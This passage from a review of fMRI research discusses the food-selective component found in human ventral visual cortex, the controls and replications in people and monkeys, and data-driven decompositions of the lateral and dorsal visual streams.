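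The score dropped sharply after the first few rounds. Five components had an average above 0.5, and the researchers analyzed only those. The same five appeared in both groups. Taking the best of 160,000 combinations inflates the score somewhat, but correlations between unrelated profiles over 515 or 1,000 photographs would rarely exceed about 0.15, so chance does not plausibly explain five components above 0.5.

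To check their names for the components, the researchers asked online participants to rate how prominent faces, bodies, text and food were in each of the 1,000 shared photographs. Ratings for scenes were odd, presumably because almost every photograph shows some kind of scene, so two specialists in scene-selective cortex rated how strongly they expected each photograph to activate it. This makes the scene check a little circular, although the scene component's match with the known scene region does not depend on the ratings.

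The correlations in the table are those that Marvi and colleagues later obtained with the same ratings.

| Component | Preferred photographs | Correlation with ratings | Highest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenes | 0.63 | Parahippocampal place area |
| 2 | Faces | 0.80 | Fusiform face area and face regions further forward |
| 3 | Food | 0.60 | Patches on both sides of the fusiform face area |
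| 4 | Text, including strings of symbols | 0.44 | Visual word form area |
| 5 | Bodies and body parts | 0.70 | Extrastriate body area and parts of the fusiform face area |

(The order reflects consistency across people.)

NSD also includes a standard localizer scan for faces, places, bodies and words, and the weights of the four familiar components agreed with the localizer's maps. The scan had no food condition because nobody expected one to be useful.

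The five components together explained about half of the repeatable variance in the second group's reliable voxels. Only 46% of the voxels in the ventral pathway counted as reliable, so this description leaves out much of the region's activity.

Little is known about the other fifteen or so components in each person. The researchers looked at the top pictures only for the five that passed the consistency rule. Some of the others may be noise, and some may reflect visual features, preferences that differ between people, or a shared preference that the algorithm divided up differently in each brain.

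Khosla and colleagues found no component for animals, which appear in many of the photographs, or for stubby and spiky shapes, although other scientists had proposed specialized responses to both. They suggest that the five components may explain those earlier findings better. That may be right, but a weaker or more variable response to animals could still be among the fifteen components that nobody inspected.

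### Testing food against colour, shape and texture

Food was an unlikely candidate for a component. Faces look alike and so do lines of text, but "apples and corn and pasta all look so unlike each other", Khosla explains in MIT News' *These neurons have food on the brain*. Most of the photographs that produced the component's strongest responses showed prepared food such as pizza, though some showed broccoli, carrots or bananas. These photographs also tended to have warm, saturated colours, curved outlines and rich texture, and the component might have been responding to any of these features.

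Khosla and colleagues measured such properties in each photograph. Their colour measures included saturation, brightness, redness and "object-colour probability", which is high for hues that occur more often in objects than in backgrounds and roughly follows the range from cool to warm. They then used regression to remove what the visual measures could predict from both the component's response and the food ratings, and correlated the remainders. This partial correlation was 0.58. When they instead removed what the food ratings could predict, the component's partial correlation with object-colour probability was 0.16.

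These figures rule out a simple preference for warm colours. They are weaker evidence against explanations based on texture or shape, because a partial correlation removes only the linear effect of the measures included in it. The texture measure was the entropy of the grey levels, which depends on how many pixels have each brightness and not on where they are, so scrambling all the pixels of a photograph would not change it.

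Three comparisons between sets of photographs dealt with the problem more directly. All used responses that the scanner had already recorded.

For the first comparison, the researchers searched each person's photographs for pairs, one with food and one without, that produced similar activity in a late layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They found 20 to 40 pairs per person, in which the two photographs had similar colours and textures in similar places. The network's responses to paired photographs had an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.16 between food photographs in general, so the pairs were much more alike than usual but could still differ considerably. The component responded more to the food photographs in all eight people (p < 0.01 in each).

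Next they tested whether the component responded to food or to warm colours. They took 50 food photographs from the 15% of each person's set with the coolest colours and compared them with warm-coloured photographs without food. The component responded more strongly to the food photographs in every person (p < 0.001). A photograph can be cool overall and still show a red tomato, so they repeated the test using the colour of the food itself and got the same result.

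Finally, the researchers tested whether the response was limited to certain kinds of food. For each layer of AlexNet, they picked 50 food photographs that were as different from one another as possible, and did the same for photographs without food. The two sets were so varied that a linear classifier using the network's features never exceeded 53% accuracy in telling them apart, when guessing would give 50%. The component still responded more to the food photographs for every layer.

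I think this is the best of the controls because it does not require anyone to guess which visual property might matter.

 Its weakness is that AlexNet's features are not the brain's, so the sets could still differ in some visual property that the network ignores.

The response did not correlate significantly with ratings of how pleasant or how exciting a picture was. But those ratings covered only 100 photographs, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

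Tissue that responds to food also tends to respond to colour. The researchers mapped how strongly each voxel's response followed colour saturation in 356 photographs without food. This map correlated at about 0.4 with the food component's weights, higher than with any other component's weights.

A link between food and colour makes some sense. Adults, young children and monkeys all rely more on colour than shape when they generalize from one food to another, but rely more on shape for other objects. Khosla and colleagues also quote a patient who lost colour vision after brain damage and could recognize peas and bananas by their shape, but found that an omelette "looks like a piece of meat". The data can't show whether the food response developed in tissue that already preferred warm colours or the colour preference is a by-product of responding to food.

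### Predictions from an encoding model

NSD covers a small part of what a person might see, and the researchers could not call the participants back to show them more, so they built an encoding model that predicts the component's response to any picture. The model passes the picture through CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and takes a weighted sum of the features in one of CLIP's layers.

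They chose the layer using the first group's data, fitted the weights to the second group's component responses, and compared the predictions with the first group's measured responses to photographs left out of the fitting. The correlation was 0.83, a good result on a demanding test, since neither the people nor the photographs had been used to fit the weights.

The researchers then ran all 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image-recognition networks, through the model. The 1,000 pictures with the highest predicted responses all showed food. When they converted the whole collection to greyscale, the predictions barely changed (r = 0.98), and the top 1,000 again all showed food.

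The responses to these pictures were predicted by a model, not measured in a brain. The model was fitted to the same NSD data that first suggested a preference for food, so the result is not an independent replication. If the component really preferred close-ups of things on plates, and the model had learned that preference from COCO photographs, food would probably still fill the top of the list. CLIP also learned from captions, so its features already reflect the categories that people name.

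The top 1,000 images are less than 0.1% of ImageNet, so they show which images get the highest predictions, but not whether every kind of food gets a higher prediction than everything else. The greyscale result needs particular caution because the model was trained only on brain responses to colour photographs. It shows that the model's predictions depend little on colour, but doesn't establish the same for the brain's response.

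The model is more useful for pictures that separate food from its usual appearance. The researchers assembled 12 pairs that look alike, such as a banana and a yellow crescent moon, and the model predicted a higher response to the food (t(11) = 3.34). The predicted difference was smaller in greyscale (t(11) = 2.44). These pairs would work well in an experiment, which should find the same differences if the food account is right.

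### Could the photographs have produced the component?

A decomposition extracts patterns shared by many responses, so a common and distinctive kind of photograph might produce its own component regardless of how the brain is organized. Food is common in NSD. Raters saw at least a little of it in 159 of the 515 photographs, nearly a third, that all eight people viewed.

Khosla and colleagues note that the component appeared separately in eight people who saw mostly different photographs. This doesn't answer the objection, because all the photographs came from COCO and would share its bias towards food.

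An abundance of food pictures is not enough by itself to produce a food component. When the researchers applied the same analysis to early visual cortex and to the dorsal and lateral visual pathways, they found no such component, although these regions had responded to the same photographs. The early layers of an artificial neural network did not produce one either.

It might still be enough in a region that represents objects. To test this, the researchers selected equal numbers of photographs from nine categories: faces, food, aeroplanes, clocks, horses, elephants, giraffes, trucks and motorcycles. Each category had between 182 and 207 photographs, depending on the person. They chose food photographs that looked as different from one another as possible, while the pictures in most other categories looked alike. If numbers or visual similarity created components, aeroplanes and clocks should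 have been more likely than food to produce one.

They ran the factorization again on the responses to these photographs. In each of the four people, the two most selective components were one for faces and one for food, and no component was nearly as selective for any other category.

The test did not give all nine categories an equal chance of producing a component. BIC now gave seven components instead of 20, so there were too few for each category to have its own. Three of the categories are large four-legged animals and another three are vehicles, which could easily share components. A component that responded equally to horses, elephants and giraffes and to nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the label for giraffes. The analysis would count it as weakly selective, despite its perfect preference for animals. Clocks resemble none of the other categories, so the lack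 of a clock component is the clearest evidence that a category can be common and uniform without producing a component.

Only the photographs had changed, so the drop from 20 components to seven also shows that the number of components depends on the stimuli, as it did for sounds.

The researchers also turned to BOLD5000, in which four other people had seen several thousand photographs, most of them only once. They did not run a new factorization on these data. BOLD5000 shares up to 1,000 photographs with NSD, and the researchers used them to find non-negative voxel weights that best reproduced the NSD food component:

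minimize ‖R − DW‖², with no entry of W below zero

Here R is the food component's response to the shared photographs, D holds the new participants' responses to them, and W has one weight per voxel. When D is replaced with the participants' responses to other BOLD5000 photographs, DW estimates the component's response to those photographs. The researchers tested this on COCO photographs that no NSD participant had seen. Food photographs again had the highest estimated responses, but only when the voxels came from the ventral pathway.

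This shows that the food response carries over to new people, another scanner and new photographs. It doesn't show that a blind search of BOLD5000 would have discovered the response, because the researchers supplied the profile they were looking for. The label-guided search for song electrodes has the same limitation, but here the non-negative weights can't create selectivity by subtracting one voxel from another.

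These analyses make it unlikely that the food component merely reflects COCO. The paper's stronger claim, that food is one of the "dominant" responses in the ventral pathway, does depend on the photographs, because a food component can explain more of the variance when food appears more often. If food had appeared in 3% of the photographs instead of 30%, the same neurons might have produced a component too weak or too variable to rank third. Khosla and colleagues reply that people spend at least an hour a day on activities full of faces, places, bodies, text and food, so NSD does not exaggerate their importance. That is a reasonable defence of the selection, but it does not show how much cortex responds to food.

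### Why earlier studies had not found it

The researchers suspected that, as with music, the food response was hard to see in individual voxels because it was mixed with other responses. They compared the food component with the average response of the 1% of voxels that had the highest weights for it. On average, the correlation with the food ratings was 0.53 for the component and 0.41 for the voxels. The component was more selective in every person. For faces, the same comparison found no significant difference (p = 0.42).

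A component pools information from thousands of voxels, so it should be less noisy than an average of 65 to 96 voxels, and less noise alone would raise its correlation with the ratings. But a face component has the same advantage, and its correlation was no higher than that of the voxel average. Mixing therefore looks like the better explanation, although the two kinds of voxel may also have differed in how noisy they were.

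The conference paper *A Highly Selective Neural Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex* (Khosla, Ratan Murty and colleagues, 2022) reports that in all eight people, every voxel in the ventral pathway was substantially less selective for food than that person's component. This comparison is less fair than the one with averaged voxels, since a single voxel is much noisier.

The gap between 0.53 and 0.41 is real but not enormous, and the voxels' own preference for food was clear. Two other groups, including the one that wrote *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, found food-selective voxels in the NSD data at about the same time without separating mixed signals. Mixing therefore can't be the only reason nobody had seen the response before. The large, varied set of food photographs and the very good scans of each person probably mattered at least as much.

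In 1999, Kanwisher and Paul Downing looked for food selectivity by comparing responses to food textures with responses to similar-looking textures. Food did not produce a higher response, so they rejected the idea.

Khosla and colleagues put the 15 pairs of images from that experiment through their encoding model. It predicted a higher response to the food textures (t(14) = 5.21), and the difference was smaller but still significant when the images were in black and white (t(14) = 2.93). They take this to suggest that the food-selective neurons would have responded in 1999, but that averaging within voxels hid their response.

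That is plausible, but the 1999 experiment and the prediction differ in two ways. The experiment measured real brain responses in voxels, while the prediction is for a component and comes from applying a model fitted to ordinary scenes to images that contain only texture. If the model is wrong about textures, the 1999 result may have been correct. Fitting the same kind of model to raw voxels would help, because it should predict little or no difference between the two kinds of texture if the authors' explanation is right. A firmer answer required new scans with controlled pictures of food, which Fang and colleagues later carried out.

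## Later tests of the food component in people and monkeys

Two other groups found food responses in the NSD scans at about the same time as Khosla and colleagues, and both analyzed voxels one at a time.

In *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, Nidhi Jain and colleagues hand-labelled the setting, contents and camera distance of the 1,000 photographs intended for all eight participants. They then fitted a linear model to each voxel and looked for places where food had a higher weight than the other labels. They found two strips of cortex, one on each side of the fusiform face area. The strips remained when they left out either photographs of things within arm's reach or close-ups.

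In *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, Pennock, Racey and colleagues began by correlating each voxel's response with the average colour saturation of the photographs, controlling for brightness. They found two saturation-responsive bands of cortex that run forward from V4, a visual area known for its role in colour, and pass on either side of the fusiform face area. The photographs that drove these bands most strongly showed foods such as bananas, doughnuts and pizza.

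The researchers then compared six predictors of the response: food, circular objects, saturation, warmth of colour, brightness, and how irregularly brightness varied across the picture. Food was the best predictor in all eight people. It was also the best predictor in 69% to 92% of individual voxels, depending on the band and hemisphere, while saturation was the best in at most 7%. Food still had a large effect when the researchers compared photographs with matched colours, and saturation had a smaller effect of its own. They call the bands food-selective but colour-biased. All six predictors together explained only 11% to 15% of the variation in the bands' average responses, although some of the remaining variation must be noise.

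Three groups had now found the food response using three methods, so it does not depend on a single method of analysis. This is still weak replication, because all three groups used data from the same eight people viewing the same COCO photographs. Anything that often appears with food in those photographs would affect all three results.

Pennock and colleagues found no consistent effect of circular objects, but COCO does not label plates, so their measure left out a round object that often accompanies food. They acknowledge this gap and the influence of photographers' habits on the collection, but argue that 73,000 varied photographs make the result unlikely to be specific to these pictures. That variety does not help much, however, if the food is usually on a plate, on a table, at about arm's length.

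### New people and greyscale pictures

Jain and colleagues also scanned four new people. They converted 82 pictures of food without backgrounds to greyscale and pasted them onto scrambled patterns. The comparison pictures showed faces, bodies, houses and words. All four people had a food-selective region next to the fusiform face area, so the response does not depend on colour or a natural scene, at least when food is compared with these four categories.

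The comparison did not include any other objects. This is a serious gap, because a region that prefers small objects in general to faces, bodies, houses and words would also have passed the test. The experiment shows that the response extends to new people and greyscale pictures, but it provides little evidence about whether the response to food differs from the response to other objects.

The region's exact position varied between people, so averaging across them would blur it. This may be another reason earlier studies missed the response. After the researchers aligned the four brains, only a few voxels were significant for food in everyone, whereas faces, bodies and places each had a clear region common to all four.

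Earlier studies had also found some responses to food. Jain and colleagues cite a review of 17 experiments, 41% of which contributed to a cluster of food responses that included the fusiform gyrus. Researchers had usually attributed such responses to appetite or attention. Attention does not explain the newer results very convincingly, because the comparison pictures included faces and bodies, which also attract attention.

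Gong, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Species and Cross-Modality Studies of Food-Specific Brain Regions*, also thought the NSD findings rested on too narrow a set of data. They showed people Chinese foods such as baozi (steamed buns), Western foods such as pizza, and pictures without food. Parts of inferotemporal cortex, the high-level visual cortex on the underside and side of the brain, responded more strongly to food, and more strongly to Chinese food than to Western food. The researchers attribute the difference between cuisines to their participants' diet. That may well be right, but the two cuisines also look different. If diet is the reason, people who grew up on Western food should show the opposite result in the same experiment.

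### Testing the component itself

These studies looked for food-selective regions. Fang and colleagues instead tested the component from the NSD decomposition in six new people, using pictures designed for the purpose.

As in the BOLD5000 analysis, they estimated the component's voxel weights in the new brains from responses to NSD photographs. They chose 50 photographs that would make the estimated food weights as precise as possible.

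Ordinary least squares shows why the choice matters. If R holds the known component responses to the chosen photographs, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, the uncertainty in a voxel's estimated weights is

Var(ŵ) = σ²(RᵀR)⁻¹

The best set of 50 photographs makes the food component's response vary widely and independently of the responses to faces, scenes and other categories. A set of 50 pizzas would be a poor choice because the component would respond about equally to all of them. With a well-chosen set, 50 photographs can be enough where the original study used thousands.

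The weights fell in broadly the same places as before. The researchers then kept them fixed and calculated the component's response to new pictures. The component responded more to food than to other things in NSD photographs that had not been used to estimate the weights, and it responded very similarly to greyscale versions of the same photographs. This confirms a prediction that Khosla and colleagues had made only with their encoding model.

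Among pictures of tabletops and similar spaces within reach, the component still preferred those with food, but the effect was smaller. It showed no significant preference for food when food and other objects appeared as cutouts on a white background. Fang and colleagues conclude that the component is not selective for all images of food and that its selectivity may depend on the surroundings.

A toy example shows what this pattern could mean. Each number is a population's response to a picture with food minus its response to a comparable picture without food.

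| What the population responds to | Natural scenes | Tabletops | Cutouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food objects anywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close views of things on a surface | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Food, but only within a scene | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mix of surface views and food within a scene | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A population that responded to food anywhere would have preferred the food cutouts, and one that responded only to close views of surfaces would have shown no preference among the tabletops. An equal mix of responses to surface views and to food within a scene gives the observed order of large, smaller and no preference. In NSD, food and its usual setting appear together so often that a decomposition could easily return both as one component. Jain and colleagues still found their strips without the close-up or within-reach photographs, which suggests that surface views do not fully explain the response.

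The experiment has appeared as a conference abstract without effect sizes, and a null result in six people does not prove that the difference is zero. The preference could also be missing because the other objects produced an unusually high response on a white background, not because the food produced a low one. Even so, this is the most direct test of the component's label, and the results only partly support it.

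### Two food clusters with different preferences

In a larger experiment, reported in *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) found two clusters of food-selective cortex. One was on the underside of the brain, between the face and scene regions, and the other was on the side, partly overlapping the tool regions. Cortinovis's doctoral thesis, *Action-Related Organization of Object Representations in Human Visual Cortex and Topographic Models*, gives the full results from 18 people.

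In one experiment, participants saw greyscale pictures on white backgrounds, with 48 in each of eight categories: faces, bodies, hands, food, tools, other objects that people handle, scenes and meaningless spiky shapes. In another, they saw food and other objects in colour or greyscale, as single items or groups of similar items, such as one apple or many. Cortinovis located the food clusters with one experiment and measured their responses with the other.

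In the first experiment, the lower cluster responded strongly to food and much less to everything else (p < 0.001 for every comparison). Greyscale images of food on a white background therefore produced the preference that Fang and colleagues did not find.

The two studies may not have measured the same thing. Cortinovis chose voxels that preferred food in controlled pictures, while Fang and colleagues used a weighted sum of voxels derived from cluttered photographs. That sum could include tissue that responds to the setting. Cortinovis also tested three times as many people, and so was more likely to detect a modest difference. The results make it likely that some tissue in this area responds to food shown without a scene, but they don't show that the NSD component does.

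In the second experiment, coloured food raised the lower cluster's response above the average for all conditions, but greyscale food did not. In the left hemisphere, groups of coloured non-food objects produced about as strong a response as food.

Greyscale food produced an above-average response in the first experiment but not in the second, probably because Cortinovis measured each response relative to the average of its own experiment. The first experiment's average included faces, hands and scenes. In the second, half of the pictures showed food and half were in colour, so the average was much harder to exceed.

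There is still a conflict over colour, because the component that Fang and colleagues measured responded similarly to colour and greyscale scenes. Other clues to food in a rich scene may explain part of this conflict, but not all of it, because Cortinovis's single items also had natural backgrounds. The two accounts of the Trento experiments also differ on the lower cluster, where the conference abstract ranks clutter ahead of colour and the thesis ranks colour first. Both properties seem to matter there, but it is unclear which matters more.

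In the cluster on the side of the brain, by contrast, colour made no difference. The cluster tended to respond more to single items than to groups, although this was not significant (p = 0.08). In the left hemisphere, it responded about as strongly to tools and the spiky shapes as to food. In the right hemisphere, it responded most strongly to food, bodies and the spiky shapes, at about the same level for all three, so the cluster was at best weakly selective for food in both hemispheres.

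There was already a hint in NSD that the two sides differ. Jain and colleagues ran PCA on the responses of food-selective voxels to food photographs. The second component, which explained about 13% of the variance, separated close-ups of a few items from wider views of places with food. The strip nearer the scene regions tended to respond more to the wider views. But Pennock and colleagues compared the responses of their two bands to each kind of food and found no clear difference.

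Khosla and colleagues' component has high weights on both sides of the fusiform face area, so it may combine two responses, much as the fMRI music component combined responses to music and song.

### Is it food, or things to pick up?

The overlap with tools fits the proposal in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* that visual cortex responds to food partly because people handle it much as they handle tools.

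The researchers who made that proposal scanned 20 people who looked at greyscale pictures of tools, other objects that people handle, animals, and foods that Americans usually eat with their hands. Food and tools each produced a stronger response than animals in much the same places. To measure the overlap in each person, they divided the area that responded more strongly to both food and tools than to animals by the area that responded more strongly to either. The overlap averaged 43% on the left side of the brain, 36% on the underside and 20% in a region of parietal cortex.

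The result on the underside of the brain is hard to interpret because everything was compared with animals. Ordinary handled objects also produced a stronger response than animals there, so food and tools could overlap only because neither is an animal. Within the tool-selective part of the underside, food produced a weaker response than any of the tools or other objects. The left side is more interesting because food and tools activated it and ordinary handled objects did not. But people can pick those objects up too, so the shared property would have to involve how people use food and tools, not just whether they can grasp them.

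Cortinovis tested the idea with a stricter comparison, which required food to produce a larger response than the average of all the other categories. On the left side of the brain, the overlap between the food and tool regions covered 51% of the smaller region. This index is more lenient than the one in the study of graspable food, on which the same overlap would be about 34% if the two regions were equal in size.

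The experiment also tested hands. The study of graspable food had predicted that responses to food and hands would overlap, because responses to hands and tools do. Cortinovis found a 35% overlap between hands and tools but only 3% between hands and food. The thesis attributes this to two separate properties. Food and tools can both be grasped, while hands and tools both act on other objects.

That explanation accounts for the overlaps, but not for the spiky shapes. The left-hand cluster responded as strongly to these shapes as to food, although they are meaningless objects that nobody has ever used. The shapes may look graspable, or the cluster may respond to the outline of any isolated object. It would help to test the cluster with pictures of equally compact foods, only some of which people eat by hand.

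### Food areas in monkeys

Researchers have looked for food areas in monkeys, where they can record from single neurons to answer questions that they cannot answer with fMRI. Gong and colleagues scanned two macaques with two sets of pictures, one from NSD and one of single objects. Both sets revealed three food-responsive patches in inferotemporal cortex, arranged from back to front. A separate optical recording of the front part of this cortex showed an area that responded most strongly to fruit.

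Bao and Gong (2025), in *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex*, repeated the search in four macaques and again found three patches. They then recorded from the middle patch with Neuropixels probes, thin needles with many recording sites along their length. The patch had a high concentration of two kinds of neurons that preferred food. One kind, nearer the surface of the cortex, was selective for food in cutouts, while the other, which was deeper, responded more strongly to food in realistic photographs.

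In the dispute about cutouts, this supports the idea that some neurons respond to food mainly within a scene, as in the third row of the toy table. But it also makes the null result with cutouts in people more puzzling. In the monkeys, the two kinds of neuron sit at different depths of the same patch, and a voxel a couple of millimetres wide covers most of the thickness of the cortex. If human cortex were arranged the same way, a typical voxel in the food region would contain both kinds, and the food component should have responded to cutouts too. People may have fewer neurons that prefer cutouts, or have them elsewhere, or six participants may have been too few to reveal their effect.

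Bao and Gong compared the species by correlating the average response of the monkey neurons with the response of each human voxel to the same pictures. The voxels with high correlations overlapped substantially with the human food areas. This is good evidence that the monkey and human areas respond alike, but not that they respond to food. If both preferred warm colours and rounded clusters rather than food, the correlation would be just as high.

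The preference for fruit, like the stronger human response to Chinese food, suggests that experience influences these areas. Monkeys are useful for testing this because what they have eaten and seen can be controlled. Experimenters could teach a monkey to eat an unfamiliar object, then test whether the neurons begin to respond to the object once it becomes food, while its appearance stays the same.

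### Categories or dimensions

A more general dispute about how to describe visual cortex underlies these disagreements. On one view, visual cortex contains regions for particular categories, now including food. On the other, each patch of cortex responds to several continuous properties of objects, and a "food region" is a patch that happens to respond to a combination of properties typical of food.

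Contier, Baker and Hebart (2023), in *Distributed representations of behaviorally-relevant object dimensions in the human visual system*, present the most complete version of the second view. They began with 4.7 million judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. A model of these judgments described 1,854 kinds of object with 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", "tool-related" and "thin/flat". They then modelled three people's brain responses to 8,740 pictures, treating each voxel's response as a weighted sum of a picture's values on these dimensions. The profiles come from people's judgments, not from the brain data as in voxel decomposition.

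These dimensions predicted brain responses better than category labels did. Voxels in most of visual cortex had sizeable weights on many dimensions, while voxels in the known category regions had only a few large weights. Contier and colleagues therefore treat category selectivity as a special case of tuning to many dimensions, in which the tuning is sparse.

One of the 66 dimensions was related to food, and its weights were high next to the fusiform gyrus. Neither the participants nor the images came from NSD, so the study provides some of the better independent evidence for a food response, even though it argues against putting categories first. However, the food dimension came from the judgments, so the study did not rediscover the response from brain data alone.

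Defenders of categories can reasonably reply that a "food-related" dimension is close to being a category that objects belong to by degrees. Contier and colleagues themselves say that earlier dimensions, such as whether an object is alive or how large it is, mostly explained brain responses less well than categories did. The dimensional model improved on categories only after it included dimensions for food, heads, body parts and tools.

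Jain and colleagues also argue that broad dimensions, such as real-world size, make the wrong predictions for food. Most food is small, but the food responses lay more in cortex that prefers large objects. Foods also look so different from one another that no simple visual property seems likely to unite them. That argument is weaker for combinations of properties, such as colour with clutter, which Cortinovis found could drive the lower cluster about as well as food.

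Causal evidence could help separate the two views, but even for faces it is mixed. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which electrical stimulation of face-selective cortex distorted people's perception of faces. They also cite a series of 64 patients with damage to this part of the brain, in which deficits limited to one category were uncommon. None of the food experiments described here tested whether the food-responsive tissue is necessary for recognizing food.

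Watson and Andrews, in *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Perceptual and Neural Responses to Natural Objects*, went further than Contier and colleagues by reducing the same 66 dimensions to five components. These still predicted responses across visual cortex and varied smoothly across it, which they take as evidence for continuous maps. But they had smoothed the data and averaged it over the three people before fitting the model. If food regions vary in position from person to person as much as Jain and colleagues found, this processing would blur small, sharply bounded patches into gradual changes.

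In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) measured selectivity for hundreds of categories in inferotemporal cortex. Faces, bodies and scenes still stood out, and some previously unknown selectivities appeared. A small set of dimensions, mainly about meaning rather than appearance, predicted how selective the response to each category was. Category selectivity is therefore real and more widespread than the classic list suggests, but its strength for each category follows from more general properties.

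The three studies on the dimensional side have a limitation similar to that of the NSD studies, because they all analyzed the same scans of three people looking at pictures from the THINGS database. Contier and colleagues also found similar maps in a separate dataset, which is more reassuring than agreement among the three analyses.

*Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) shows how hard it is to infer a label from top pictures. It describes a search for the images that best characterize known visual regions, and food was unexpectedly common among those for the visual word form area. The paper suggests that dense textures and repeated circles in food pictures resemble strings of letters. The region's voxels might also pick up part of the nearby food response. Nobody would rename it a food area on this evidence, because decades of experiments have shown that it responds to words. The food component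 lacks a similar body of experiments that could correct a mistaken label.

Much of the disagreement is about words, since a patch of cortex with one large weight on a food-related dimension and almost nothing else is a food region by any ordinary standard. The two views make different predictions about objects that look like food but aren't, and about food that doesn't look like food. The lower cluster's response to groups of coloured objects favours the view based on dimensions in the first case. The second case remains largely untested.

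### What the label "food" can mean

Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers propose framework to identify food selectivity origins in the brain* describes a proposal, by a team that includes Leila Wehbe, Michael Tarr and Maggie Henderson, that visual and nonvisual signals both contribute to the food response. Wehbe and Tarr had led the study by Jain and colleagues, which suggested that taste, reward and the social setting of meals might all play a part.

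Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026), in *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, provide modest support. They showed 96 pictures of food to 25 women and compared the patterns of brain activity with several descriptions of the pictures. Visual descriptions explained the patterns best, especially in early visual cortex. The women's judgments of how fattening or healthy the foods were had a smaller but reliable relation to activity in higher visual areas. Foods high and low in calories, such as cake and lettuce, often look different, so this relation need not come from knowledge about nutrition.

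For now, "food" is a fair name for the component if it means the kind of content that drives the response in everyday photographs. Results from new participants and from greyscale scenes support that use. The name shouldn't imply that the component responds to every picture of food, that a single population of neurons produces the response, or that the neurons involved represent whether something is edible.

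A stronger test would require pictures that separate food from the objects and settings it usually appears with. Researchers could show the same bread roll on a plate, on a workbench and on a white background, with a sponge of the same shape and colour in each place. They could also run a blind factorization on the responses to a large set of such pictures. Fang and colleagues applied the NSD component to new brains, so their experiment could show where its selectivity fails, but not whether a better-balanced set of pictures would have produced a different component.

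## Searches in other visual areas and for many more patterns

Khosla and colleagues had run their factorization on visual areas outside the ventral pathway, but only to check whether a food component appeared there. Marvi and colleagues asked which components those areas contain.

### Components in the lateral and dorsal streams

Visual information spreads forward from the back of the brain along at least three routes, called streams. The ventral stream, or ventral pathway, is important for recognizing objects. The dorsal stream runs towards the top of the brain and helps guide actions such as reaching for a cup. The lateral stream runs along the side and handles motion and social information, such as what other people are doing.

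Marvi and colleagues applied Bayesian NMF to each stream separately in the four NSD participants who had finished every session. As in the food study, they kept only the components most consistent across participants.

They then looked at the photographs that produced the highest and lowest responses, proposed a label for each component, and collected ratings to test the labels. The questions included how much motion was occurring in the picture and to what extent the viewer could reach its contents by moving only their arms. Each of 125 online participants answered one question about 250 photographs, so each photograph got about six ratings per question.

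In the ventral stream, the five familiar components correlated with the ratings, with coefficients from 0.439 for text to 0.799 for faces. The labels fitted less well elsewhere. The last column of the table gives the squared correlation, the share of a component's variation that the ratings account for.

| Stream | Proposed label | Correlation with ratings | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
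| Lateral | Implied motion | 0.660 | 44% |
| Lateral | Group interactions | 0.454 | 21% |
| Lateral | Hand actions | 0.448 | 20% |
| Lateral | Reachable spaces | 0.310 | 10% |
| Lateral | Scenes | 0.299 | 9% |
| Dorsal | Implied motion | 0.428 | 18% |
| Dorsal | Scenes | 0.393 | 15% |

(The paper's discussion lists group interactions instead of implied motion for the dorsal stream, and its abstract calls the dorsal components "less interpretable", so those two labels are especially provisional.)

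A component can be consistent across people and still be poorly labeled. The lateral scene component passed the consistency test, but ratings of scenes account for only 9% of its variation. Although noise in the ratings must explain some of the rest, the component may well respond mainly to something nobody has named.

Implied motion is the best-supported of the new labels, but there are obvious alternatives. A photograph of people playing football scores highly for motion, interaction and bodies, and the lateral stream includes body-selective cortex. The paper reports only how each component correlates with its own label, so it doesn't show that "implied motion" fits better than "bodies in action".

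This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for music or food. The labels were tested on the same photographs that had suggested them. The analysis left out the other four NSD participants, who could have served as a confirmation group, as they did for food. Nobody used matched photographs to rule out simpler visual explanations or scanned new people. By contrast, researchers found the music component again when they decomposed the responses of new listeners, and they later recorded a preference for music directly from single electrodes.

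Video studies give some support to a social role for the lateral stream. Zhao, McMahon and Isik (2024), in *Separate Neural Representations for Physical and Communicative Social Interactions*, decomposed responses to short clips and found different components for physical interaction and for communication between people. A later abstract, *Distinct neural responses for body movement, interpersonal physical interactions, and communicative interactions* (Zhao, McMahon and Isik, 2025), also separates out body movement. These components do not correspond one-to-one with those found using photographs. "Group interactions" could easily cover both kinds of interaction, and a still picture often doesn't show which kind it is.

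### From a few components to thousands

Naming each component by looking at its top pictures takes time. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) automated this step for all eight NSD participants.

They divided visual cortex into 19 standard regions, from primary visual cortex to the fusiform face area, and decomposed each region separately. They compared PCA, NMF and ICA with sparse autoencoders, which researchers normally use to interpret artificial neural networks. As a baseline, they also treated each voxel as a separate component.

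Let x be a region's response to one picture, with one number per voxel. The sparse autoencoder turns it into a list of activations, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = ReLU(Ax) and x̂ = Bh

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and B to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σh

This trades off a good fit against sparse activity, as in the song study, and λ again sets the size of the penalty. Each column of B is a set of voxel weights, and h contains the matching components' responses to the picture. This is another version of D ≈ RW, with non-negative responses and weights that can be negative.

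The largest version had four times as many components as the region had voxels. With that many components, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild any response exactly, and the penalty favours those that use few components at a time. In tests on one participant, removing the penalty reduced the share of concepts this version could match from 25.0% to 18.2%.

Ten thousand photographs per person are not many for training such a large model, so Wasserman and colleagues added predicted responses to about 120,000 more COCO pictures that no participant had seen. The predictions came from the encoding model in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024). This model trains on many people's scans at once and learns a separate set of numbers, called an embedding, to describe each voxel.

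### How the software proposes and scores names

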